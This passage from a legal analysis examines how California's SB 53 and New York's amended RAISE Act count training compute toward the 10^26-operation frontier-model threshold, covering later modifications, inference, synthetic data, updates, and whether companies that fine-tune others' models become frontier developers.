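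Under another clause, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient became the large developer and took over the duties. Downloading the weights or paying for access did not make someone a large developer. The act had no separate rule on fine-tuning by a second company and did not specify whether later training counted toward the 10^26-operation threshold.

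### The amendment of March 2026

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but she and the legislative leaders had already agreed to replace that version. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' announcement, presented the signing as a victory over heavy lobbying by technology companies. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the leaders had promised to replace the tests based on compute cost with a $500 million revenue test, lower the penalties, and create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* also reports that lawmakers agreed to changes Hochul had requested.

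Bores introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed the Senate's version on March 27, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) records. The original act was to take effect 90 days after signing, and the New York State Senate's *Severability* (2025), a page from the superseded version, gives that date as March 19. On paper, the first RAISE Act was therefore in force for eight days before the amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

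The amendment replaced the entire first text. The New York State Senate adopted California's definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model and the two classes of developer, along with the sentence on later training. The amendment removed the definition of knowledge distillation and the part of the frontier model definition that covered distilled models. It also removed the duty to test for modification, added software and increased computational resources, as well as the ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk. The new text does not list the changes to a model that large frontier developers must consider when assessing catastrophic risk.

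New York's definition of deployment still includes making a model available to others for "combination with other software". Catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The rule that made a model's buyer its new large developer was also removed. A large frontier developer must now renew the disclosure statement it files with the state after a transfer of ownership.

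New York changed some of California's provisions, but not in ways that affect which models the laws cover. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the company approaches each one. New York also omitted the clause that encourages reports about smaller foundation models.

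The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the official text of section 1420 of the General Business Law as revised on April 3, matches the bill except in how it prints the exponent in 10^26. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the same ten sections of Article 44-B as the bill, numbered 1420 to 1429, and the same effective date. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, an unofficial copy checked against the official site on November 14, 2026, shows no further change. The codified sections omit the bill's opening findings, which set out the Legislature's intent.

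### Later changes under the successive texts

The table compares how the definitions and testing duties treated changes to a model. The current laws share a column because their definitions are the same on these points.

| | SB 1047, final text (2024) | First RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | SB 53 and the current RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning** | Created a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. Less compute at more than $10 million made a derivative. Developers had to test for risks from fine-tuning of any size. | No separate rule in the definitions. Large developers had to test whether modification would increase risk. | Counts toward 10^26 operations when "the developer" applies it to a preceding foundation model. |
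| **Knowledge distillation** | The student was covered only if its own training passed the compute and cost tests. | The student was a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. | No express rule. |
| **Added software, such as retrieval or tools** | A covered model combined with other software was a derivative. | Did not affect the definition, but large developers had to test whether it would increase risk. | Not named among the changes that count toward 10^26 operations. |
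| **Extra inference compute** | Not named, but arguably a "post-training modification", which could be "by any means". | Did not affect the definition, but large developers had to test whether it would increase risk. | Not named in the definitions. |

SB 1047 put altered copies of a model in their own legal category. Except for distilled models, the first RAISE Act instead required the developer to anticipate alterations when testing the original. The current laws do neither. They require a new report for a substantially modified version, but this helps only if the original already qualifies as a frontier model.

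### The stated reasons

The California record gives only general reasons for narrowing SB 53. The committee attributed the September changes to the opposition's concerns, without matching each change to a particular objection. Some changes went against the trade groups' requests, such as raising the revenue test when the groups wanted the bill to cover small developers of dangerous models. The committee described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Anthropic, which supported it, also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. A law that mainly requires disclosure has less need of a category for derivatives than one that requires developers to prevent harm, but neither the veto message nor the September analysis gives this as a reason for omitting the category.

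New York's stated aim was to match California. AI Law Wiki describes the amendment as bringing the state's requirements closer to California's, and Wiley notes that some key definitions now align. In its findings, the Legislature stresses transparency, timely incident reports and care proportionate to foreseeable risk, but it does not explain why distilled models should no longer qualify or why developers no longer need to test for modification.

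Courts sometimes treat the deletion of a provision as evidence that a legislature wanted the opposite result. A company that distils a frontier model could therefore argue that New York considered covering distilled models and decided against it. The argument would be stronger if the Legislature had deleted only the distillation provision from the definition. Instead, it replaced the entire article with one modelled on California's bill, which had never contained a distillation provision.

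## The same developer adds training, retrieval, memory or tools: what counts toward 10^26

A developer that keeps training its own model must add the new operations to the earlier total, no matter how long after release the training happens. Retrieval, persistent memory and tools probably do not count, and building them takes so little compute that counting it would rarely matter. The harder cases arise when a developer runs a model to produce data for more training, because those operations are both inference and a step in training.

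### The definition, phrase by phrase

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, gives the definition both states use. A frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That quantity "shall include" compute for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

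The words "trained using" make training compute the measure, regardless of what the model can do or how much compute is used to run it. The definition of a frontier developer also refers to compute used "to train" the model, and it includes compute the developer intends to use. A company that plans an initial run of 7.5 × 10^25 operations followed by 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier developer from the day the initial run begins. If it decides on the reinforcement learning only afterwards, it becomes a frontier developer when it starts that second stage.

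"Shall" means that the developer must count the listed items. "Include" usually introduces an incomplete list, so other compute may count too. But the second sentence only explains the quantity in the first, which is the compute used to train the model, so anything else that counts must also be training compute in some sense.

The last phrase fills a gap in SB 1047, whose fine-tuning rules applied only if the original model was already covered. In the current laws, the "preceding" model can be any foundation model, even one well below the threshold. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning now has a frontier model. Neither law defines "developer" as a standalone term, which causes considerable difficulty only when a second company does some of the work.

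Lawyers have read the definition as a running total of compute. *California SB 53*, a guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins (Acheson and Epstein, 2025), advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate each one's cumulative compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the count as covering initial training and later modifications.

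### Are retrieval, memory and tools "material modifications"?

A product with search, memory and tools can do far more than its model alone, and one can reasonably argue from the text of both laws that these additions are modifications. Both laws define an artificial intelligence model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a foundation model is one kind of artificial intelligence model. A coding agent as a whole fits that definition, because its weights, stored notes and tools together determine how it responds to a request. If the whole agent is the model, then adding memory modifies the model, and memory that lets it carry a project from one week to the next is surely a material modification.

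The phrase itself doesn't rule this out, because neither law defines "material modifications" or requires that a modification change the weights. The California law's purpose also gives the argument some support. The Legislature wanted to alert the public to risks from the "very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", and GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026, first published by the Carnegie Endowment) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A developer whose system reached the frontier through better scaffolding would have evidence worth publishing.

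The opposing argument is stronger. When a list ends in a general phrase, courts often limit the phrase to things of the same kind as the items before it, a principle called *ejusdem generis*. A sign banning "cars, motorcycles or other vehicles" from a park probably does not ban pushchairs. Under a related principle, *noscitur a sociis*, courts interpret words in light of the words around them. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both kinds of training that change the weights, so "other material modifications" most naturally means other changes of that sort.

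Courts also avoid interpretations that make words in a statute redundant. The narrower reading does not do this, because "other material modifications" would still cover changes to the weights that are not quite fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, a developer might continue the original training on new text, enlarge the network and train the added part, or merge the weights of two models.

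Courts generally presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute, and other definitions treat the model as separate from the software around it. To "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Retrieval systems and tools are other software, so adding them looks like combination, which this list distinguishes from modification. Both laws also exclude some harms caused by a frontier model "in combination with other software", which would make little sense if the combination were the model.

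The separate definition of "model weight" is of limited help in deciding whether a model is more than its weights. It describes weights as numbers that training adjusts, which fits the idea that a trained model consists of its weights. But it also places the weights "in" a frontier model and says they only help determine the output, so the model may contain something more, which could simply be the fixed set of calculations that uses the weights. The word "system" is weak evidence that the law covers whole products, because the definition containing it closely follows the OECD's widely used definition of an AI system. The drafters seem to have borrowed standard wording, and there is no sign that they meant to regulate whole products.

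SB 1047 listed access to tools or data among its post-training modifications, but SB 53, from the same sponsor a year later, does not. A court might give this omission a little weight, but not much, because SB 1047 never became law and used the term for a different purpose. The legislative record is better evidence of SB 53's purpose. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the Department of Technology could recommend new definitions based on a model's capabilities. Legislators evidently knew that the existing test didn't measure capabilities and expected to address this by amending the law.

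On this reading, the line falls roughly where *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) separates techniques that alter a model's parameters from those that work only through its input. Retrieval and written notes change only the input. Modules that a developer attaches to an unchanged base model form another category in the taxonomy and are less straightforward. One common fine-tuning method trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. The compute should count because this is still fine-tuning. A calculator or web browser attached to the same model has no weights to train.

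Officials could settle the question more firmly. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page that invited public comments on the definitions until June 2026, repeats them without guidance on which changes count. The department can only make recommendations, but New York's new office can adopt regulations implementing the RAISE Act under section 1429, according to the text on the New York State Senate's website. These regulations could presumably include counting rules.

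### A worked example

The dispute over memory and tools matters less than its length suggests, because a modification that counts adds to the total only the operations used to make it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters on 2.5 × 10^13 tokens. This takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 7.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter below the 10^26 threshold. The table adds the operations from four later activities to that figure, one activity at a time, as if all of them counted.

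| Later activity | Operations | Total with the original training |
|---|---|---|
| A small model with 10^9 parameters indexes 10^10 tokens of stored records for searching | 2 × 10^19 | 7.500002 × 10^25 |
| The main model reads 10^10 tokens of its past work to turn them into notes | 10^22 | 7.501 × 10^25 |
| The developer applies reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Customers use the model to process 10^14 tokens | 10^26 | 1.75 × 10^26 |

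Reinforcement learning takes the model's training compute over the 10^26 threshold. Building a memory store does not come close, even when the large model does the reading itself. The model would have to read 2.5 × 10^13 tokens, as many as in its original training, to use the remaining 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

The dispute could matter in one way. If retrieval were a modification, a regulator might argue that all the compute spent processing retrieved text was "for" that modification, which would add years of ordinary use to the count. The verb "applies" counts against this argument, because a developer applies a modification when it makes the change, and customers only use the result afterwards.

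The example also exceeds the threshold by only 5 percent, so the method of estimation could affect whether the model counts as a frontier model. A shortcut that left out 4.9 percent of the compute, just within the Frontier Model Forum's allowance, would lower the estimate to 9.99 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it applies the EU's AI Act, accept any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. The state definitions include no margin of error, so a developer this close to the threshold would be wise to assume that it is covered.

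### Why inference does not count

Customers' use of the model is the only other entry in the table large enough to matter. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the model would process 10^12 tokens daily. Counting that use would take the model over the threshold in 25 days, and inference alone would reach 10^26 operations in 100 days. With one million users, crossing the threshold would take almost seven years. If customer use counted, two identical models could have different legal status because one had sold better, and developers could not know before release whether their models would become frontier models.

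Under the current wording, the compute used to answer customers' questions (inference) does not count toward the threshold, because answering a question does not train the model and neither definition refers to compute used after training except for further modifications. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, similarly found that none of the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice attaches any obligation to inference.

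Ansari considers this a serious omission. An ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons at greater length. This is a good reason to doubt training compute as a measure of what a system can do, but adding up all inference would not solve the problem. If the example model uses ten million tokens on one hard problem, it performs 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold. Ten thousand such problems would add as much to a running total as 100 million simple questions of a thousand tokens each. A useful test would have to measure how much compute a system can use on a single task.

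Legislators would also need a way to collect the figures. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers a rule that counts all the compute used in a model's development and deployment, with cloud providers watching for unusually heavy inference. Legislators would have to expand existing laws to allow this, and the monitoring would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because someone would have to find out what the compute was for.

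### Compute spent on producing training data

Some inference is part of training, such as the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. If the developer in the example trains once on every token that the model generates, its 3 × 10^25 operations correspond to 7.5 × 10^12 tokens:

- generating the attempts: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (7.5 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^24 operations
- updating the weights: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (7.5 × 10^12) = 2.25 × 10^25 operations

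Counting the first figure raises the model's total from 9.75 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model, to 1.05 × 10^26, which is above it.

The computing used to generate attempts should count, because both laws include computing "for" reinforcement learning, which requires attempts. That wording covers more than the operations that adjust the weights. Counting the attempts can raise the total by much more than in this example. A developer that trains on only the best tenth of the attempts uses 20 operations per parameter on generating all of them for every six on updates.

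It is less clear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. Synthetic data here means text that a model writes for a developer to use in ordinary training. One could argue that generating it is preparation, like scanning books, and that training begins only when the developer feeds the text to the model. Epoch AI cites phi-4, a small Microsoft model, as an extreme case in which generating synthetic data took about 25 percent of the pre-training compute budget. If the example developer used a quarter of 7.5 × 10^25 operations to generate synthetic data, on top of the training itself, its total would rise to 9.4 × 10^25, and a fairly modest round of fine-tuning would then take it over 10^26.

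Unlike the EU's AI Act, the state laws do not mention synthetic data. But because "include" leaves the list open, a regulator could argue that a model "was trained using" the compute that generated its training text. The argument is strongest when the developer generated the text specifically for that model and weakest when it found the text on the public internet.

The European Commission draws a similar distinction in much more detail. It tells developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, and compute for safety tests or research that informed staff but was not used to train the model. It also excludes the training of reward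 models, the separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning.

These guidelines aren't binding in either state, but a developer without its own method could reasonably start from them. It should be careful with reward models, because training one is computing for reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense, and a state regulator could fairly disagree with the Commission. Such questions affect a growing share of total training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year.

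### Updates after release

Neither definition has a cut-off at release, so the total keeps rising for as long as the developer updates the weights of a model in use. Suppose the developer of the 7.5 × 10^25 model skips the large round of reinforcement learning and instead runs a daily update of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. After 250 days the total reaches 10^26, and the next update makes the model a frontier model, although it may differ very little from the previous day's version.

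Small daily updates seem to count toward the threshold, because the laws refer to "any subsequent" fine-tuning. If they never counted, a company could avoid the threshold by dividing one large run into many pieces. The developer might still argue that the phrase "other material modifications" implies that fine-tuning counts only if it is material too, and that no single daily update is. The European Commission's guidelines tell developers whose first estimate is below the EU threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life. The state laws have no such instruction, but a company near the threshold has the same practical need to keep records. The total determines only whether the model is a frontier model, not whether an update requires a new transparency report.

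If each customer's copy learns separately, each copy has its own total. A million copies that each receive 10^19 operations of further training use 10^25 operations between them, but each copy's total rises by only a ten-millionth of the threshold. Their training would count toward a single total only if the developer merged what they had learned into one set of weights.

Some recent designs make it harder to separate memory from training. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes machines whose networks for perceiving, reasoning and acting stay frozen after they leave the laboratory. Each machine stores new skills in a separate memory, each in one step, without the repeated error corrections of ordinary training. *SoftModel* (2026) keeps a few kilobytes of permanently trainable weights outside the main language model. Lawyers could dispute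 whether either system is training after its release, but the answer would make little difference to the compute total, since training 10,000 weights on a trillion examples takes about 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a billionth of the 10^26 threshold.

### Memories that become training data

Persistent memory matters more to the compute total when a developer later trains the model on what it has stored. Suppose the example model, still at 7.5 × 10^25 operations, has written 7.5 × 10^12 tokens of records while working for customers, and the developer trains it once on all of them. This training takes 2.25 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 9.75 × 10^25. Writing the records had already taken 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26 if they counted.

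The figures are the same as for reinforcement learning, but here the model did the original work because customers asked for it. The developer would have used that compute whether or not it kept the records. The better view is that this compute stays outside the total, while any compute used to grade, sort or rewrite the records for training is included. The European Commission's general rule might lead to a different answer, because it covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. A company that offered a free service mainly to collect records for training would also find it hard to argue that the compute used to produce them was unrelated to training.

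The choice will usually make no difference. Training on only the most useful 1 percent of these records would take 2.25 × 10^23 operations, or about 0.2 percent of the threshold. Such training can change a model's abilities a good deal while adding little to its compute total.

### What a new version inherits

If a developer builds a new version from an earlier model's weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the new version's total, whatever the new version is called. This is because the total runs from the "original training run" through every later modification. If the developer releases three successive updates of the example model, each adding 10^25 operations, their totals are 8.5 × 10^25, 9.5 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^26. Only the third is a frontier model. The earlier versions stay below the threshold even if the company continues to sell them, since each "was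 trained using" less compute.

A model's compute count starts at zero if the developer trains it from random weights, even if the same staff build it using the same data and the lessons of the previous model. Training it on an older model's outputs raises the separate problem of distillation.

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the original model into two specialised models, one for programming and one for medicine, using 2 × 10^25 operations for each. The developer has now used 1.15 × 10^26 operations in all, but neither model is a frontier model because each has a total of only 9.5 × 10^25. If the developer then merges the two sets of weights, the combined model should have a total of 1.15 × 10^26, with the shared original run counted once. The state laws have no rule on merging, but this total follows from treating the merger as a modification of both models. The European Commission also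 counts the compute behind any weights that a developer combines.

Automated training loops can produce many such branches. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes one in which a 4-billion-parameter model proposes its own tasks, a program checks its answers, and the model trains on the results, roughly doubling its accuracy on a fresh exam. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared newly trained candidates with the current best model, then used the promoted model to explore tasks that the previous generation had not reliably solved. At frontier scale, a developer running such a loop would have to track which earlier models each promoted model was built from. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, the training of the losing candidates would not count. The attempts that the winners learned from would still count, by the same reasoning as in reinforcement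 learning.

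## Another company builds on the model: who counts as the frontier developer

A company that further trains someone else's model is probably a frontier developer only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. The wording of both laws supports this reading but doesn't settle the question. Unlike the EU's guidelines, neither law has a specific rule for companies that modify other people's models, so the answer depends on how two definitions fit together.

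### Two definitions and two readings

The definition of a frontier model counts the compute for "the original training run" and for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It does not require the same company to do both. In AGORA's copy of the California law, the definition of a frontier developer covers someone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model, but only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the model definition's specifications. The bill on the New York State Senate website has the same wording.

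Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. On the cumulative reading, the second company is a frontier developer. It has trained a model, because fine-tuning is a form of training. The model definition refers to "a" preceding foundation model, which can be anyone's, so the new model's total includes the first company's operations and comes to 1.1 × 10^26. The developer definition uses the same compute requirement as the model definition, so the second company must also include the first company's operations when it counts its own use.

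Under the own-compute reading, the total for the model is correct, but the second company is not a frontier developer. The model definition sets how much computing is needed and what kinds count, and the developer definition adds that "the person" must have used it. A company that downloads finished weights benefits from the computing that produced them but has not used it, just as a restaurant that buys bread has not used the baker's oven. The second company has used 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

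People were arguing over this before the bill passed. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay published during the Legislature's final deliberations, stressed that the person who trained the model, "not someone else", must have used the compute. It concluded that a company with more than $500 million in revenue could avoid the heavier duties by licensing and customising another developer's model. In reply, a reader quoted the bill's sentence on later modifications and asked why someone who fine-tunes a model would not have to count the original training run.

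### Which reading fits the text better

Under the cumulative reading, the "has used" clause adds little, because anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically satisfy it. Defenders of this reading can answer that the drafters needed the clause to cover unfinished models. A company that has only begun training has not yet used 10^26 operations, so the drafters added "intends to use" for unfinished models and kept "has used" for finished ones. That explains the two verbs, but not why their subject is "the person", since the drafters could have referred to the compute that the model has received or will receive.

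The revenue test also supports the reading that a company counts only its own compute. The definition of a large frontier developer expressly includes affiliates' revenue, but there is no similar provision for compute. It would be odd if a company had to count an unrelated company's compute when the law does not expressly require it to count its parent's.

The legislative record also provides some support. In its analysis for the September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a frontier developer as a person who "has access to the level of compute required" for a frontier model. The paraphrase is loose, since a company can have access to a cluster without using it, but it still describes a company with enormous computing resources, which a hospital that spends $8,000 on fine-tuning does not have. SB 1047's sponsors had likewise treated successive fine-tuners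 separately.

Law firms have not settled who counts as the frontier developer. Nelson Mullins advises estimating each model's cumulative compute, which suggests that a fine-tuner should count the original training run. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) refers to modifications "applied to the model" without specifying who applies them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises an organisation to ask whether "its current training" exceeds or will exceed the threshold, which is closer to the own-compute reading. None of the three firms discusses the conflict between the definitions.

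### What each reading does to the law's purpose

The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but the cumulative reading could burden many of them. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Shockwave* reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba published a Qwen model trained with more than 10^26 operations, everyone who fine-tuned it would become a frontier developer under that reading. Most would have only the lighter duties and face no fine.

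Large companies outside the AI industry would have more duties. According to *More on SB 53*, about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, retailers and hospital systems. Any of them that lightly fine-tuned a frontier model would take on the full set of duties, including regularly sending the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. By contrast, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identifies only two publicly known frontier developers as of late January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was a large frontier developer.

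The own-compute reading also fits the Legislature's wish for companies to know early whether the law applies to them. A company can plan its own compute but may be unable to find out how much someone else used.

But the Legislature also wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems, and the own-compute reading serves that goal badly. Suppose three unrelated companies train the same model in turn, using 4 × 10^25 operations each. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model on the natural reading of the definition. Under the own-compute reading, however, it has no frontier developer, because no company used more than 4 × 10^25, and only frontier developers must publish reports and disclose incidents. The first company also has no duty to guard against what the others do. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that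 SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not impose liability on developers for downstream misuse.

This gap is a good reason to amend the laws but a weaker reason to ignore the words "the person has used", especially since the Legislature expected that it might need to legislate further for smaller companies' models.

### Curl's dilemma

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asked whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the compute used to train the original model. He thought the statute "seems to say yes", but saw problems whichever way officials decided. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively. If it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, counting the original training compute might make Airbnb a frontier developer, even though its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. If officials excluded that compute, application companies such as Cursor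 (programming), Harvey (legal work) and Character.AI (chatbot companions) could avoid the law by fine-tuning open-weight models, even if their products were close to the frontier.

The third problem Curl raised was that Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so a company building on Qwen or a regulator might not know whether the total exceeds 10^26 operations.

Curl based his answer on the definition of a frontier model and did not discuss the words "has used" in the definition of a frontier developer. Those words largely resolve his worry about Airbnb, which would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself to be a frontier developer. They also reduce the problem of secrecy, because regulators would still need a company's own figures but not Alibaba's. If the company's own training exceeds the threshold, the base model's compute can only raise the total further,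 and if it falls short, the company is not a frontier developer however much the base model used.

Airbnb might not qualify as a frontier developer even under a cumulative count of training compute. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B activates 9.4 percent of its weights for each token, or about 22 billion parameters. Reaching 10^26 operations with that many active parameters would take about 760 trillion training tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its much larger Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens.

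The "has used" clause does not address Curl's worry about application companies, because it confirms that they can build on a powerful base model without counting the compute used to train it. As a compromise, he proposes counting a model's cumulative compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but exclude Airbnb. This would close much of the gap, though regulators would again need the undisclosed figures and would have to decide what makes an AI business substantial. Curl assigned the task to California's Department of Technology, which can only recommend such a change to the Legislature.

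### Four companies

The table applies both readings to four companies that build on a model somebody else trained. The last two columns show whether each company is a frontier developer.

| What the company does | Its own training compute | Total behind the model | Cumulative reading | Own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a frontier model over the internet and adds memory and tools | None | 2 × 10^26 | No | No |
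| Builds scaffolding around an open-weight model | None | 9 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Fine-tunes a frontier model on a billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | 2.00006 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Trains another company's base model heavily | 9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

A company that calls a model over the internet has not trained it, however capable the company's agent becomes. DWT states that companies that "only use, deploy, license, host, or build applications" on other developers' models are not frontier developers, including those that reach the models through an interface. Such a company would be a frontier developer only if memory and tools counted as material modifications and the original developer's compute counted toward its total. That reading would also cover almost every business with a chatbot built on a frontier model, which is a good reason to reject at least one of its two assumptions.

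New York's act allows a fine of $1,000 a day for not filing the required disclosure statement, but this penalty probably does not apply to companies that merely build on a model. It covers "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the statement, yet the act does not define "large frontier model", and only large frontier developers have to file.

If the underlying model is below the threshold, as in the second case, there may be no frontier developer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, shows how capable such a system might be. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports the company's claim that K3 performed competitively with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 104 billion for each token, according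 to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. With that many active parameters, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many as it used for K2, unless reinforcement learning supplied the rest of the compute. If K3's total is below the threshold, a company could give it tools, persistent memory and weeks of working time without either law applying to anyone.

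The choice of reading matters most for a company that lightly fine-tunes a frontier model. The company's own compute is 0.006 percent of the threshold, so whether it counts as a frontier developer depends entirely on whether the original model's training compute is added to its own. DWT's list of exempt activities does not resolve this because it does not include fine-tuning.

The larger a company's share of a model's total training compute, the narrower the range in which the readings differ. If that share is *s*, they differ only when the total is between 10^26 and 10^26 ÷ *s*. A company that supplies three quarters of the compute is a frontier developer on both readings once the total passes 1.33 × 10^26. For the light fine-tuner, which supplies about 0.003 percent, the upper limit is more than 3 × 10^30, so the readings will differ for every frontier model it could realistically fine-tune.

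### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, one of the companies Curl named, has since documented its own heavy training of another company's model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor compared several base models and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large dataset consisting mostly of code. It then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, updating all the weights. Both stages plainly count as training under the two laws.

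According to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026), Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted platform for reinforcement learning and inference, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Renting a platform should not change who the developer is, because the company that orders and directs a training run uses the compute in the ordinary sense, and most AI companies rent at least some of their machines.

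In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, trained from the same base. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85 percent of the compute budget went on Cursor's additional training. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5 Review 2026* divides the rest equally between Kimi K2 and the further training that turned it into K2.5, at 7.5 percent each. These shares make it possible to estimate the total:

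- Kimi K2: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10 active parameters) × (1.55 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations
- whole model: (3 × 10^24) ÷ 0.075 ≈ 4 × 10^25
- Cursor's share: 0.85 × (4 × 10^25) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25

The estimate is rough, but even with Moonshot's compute included, the total is only about 40 percent of the threshold. Cursor's Composer 2.5 therefore seems to fall outside both laws on either reading. Curl was right that an application company could get close to the frontier this way, since the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on programming benchmarks.

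If Cursor had trained a later Composer model with the same proportions but a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, its own share would have been 9.35 × 10^25, and it would have been a frontier developer only on the cumulative reading. Above a total of about 1.18 × 10^26, it would have been a frontier developer on both readings.

Cursor might also have argued that Composer 2 falls outside both laws, because they cover only general-purpose foundation models and the technical report describes Composer 2 as a "specialized model". A court would probably still consider it a foundation model, since it also answers questions, writes plans and monitors long-running jobs, and programming itself covers a wide range of work. The argument would be stronger for a model restricted to something like reading X-rays.

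### Joint training and corporate groups

The Decoder reported in May that Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX and xAI, using ten times the compute. If that means ten times the total compute behind Composer 2.5, the new model would use about 4 × 10^26 operations, far above the threshold. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the companies were about to launch their first jointly developed model. Training from scratch avoided the problem of an inherited base, but joint development raised the question of which company was the developer, because SpaceX did not complete its purchase of Cursor until August (Cursor, 2026).

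When separate companies train a model together, the better reading is that both have used the compute for the whole run, because each took part in directing that compute towards a shared model. Each could still argue that the other used it, for example if one supplied the chips and the other supplied the data and training methods. New York's law makes joint use easier to establish because it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The group can then be the frontier developer, and its members' compute counts together. California's chapter on frontier models doesn't define "person".

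The difference could matter within a single corporate group. Suppose a parent company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and its subsidiary adds 2 × 10^25. In New York, the two companies would probably be acting in concert, so their compute would be added together, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. In California, a strict own-compute reading would leave each below the threshold. A court might disregard a division of work that the group had adopted to avoid the law, but the definition does not require it to.

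New York's wording would not resolve every case of successive training. Strangers who download a model, train it further and publish the result are not acting in concert merely because each builds on the previous one's work.

### Distillation

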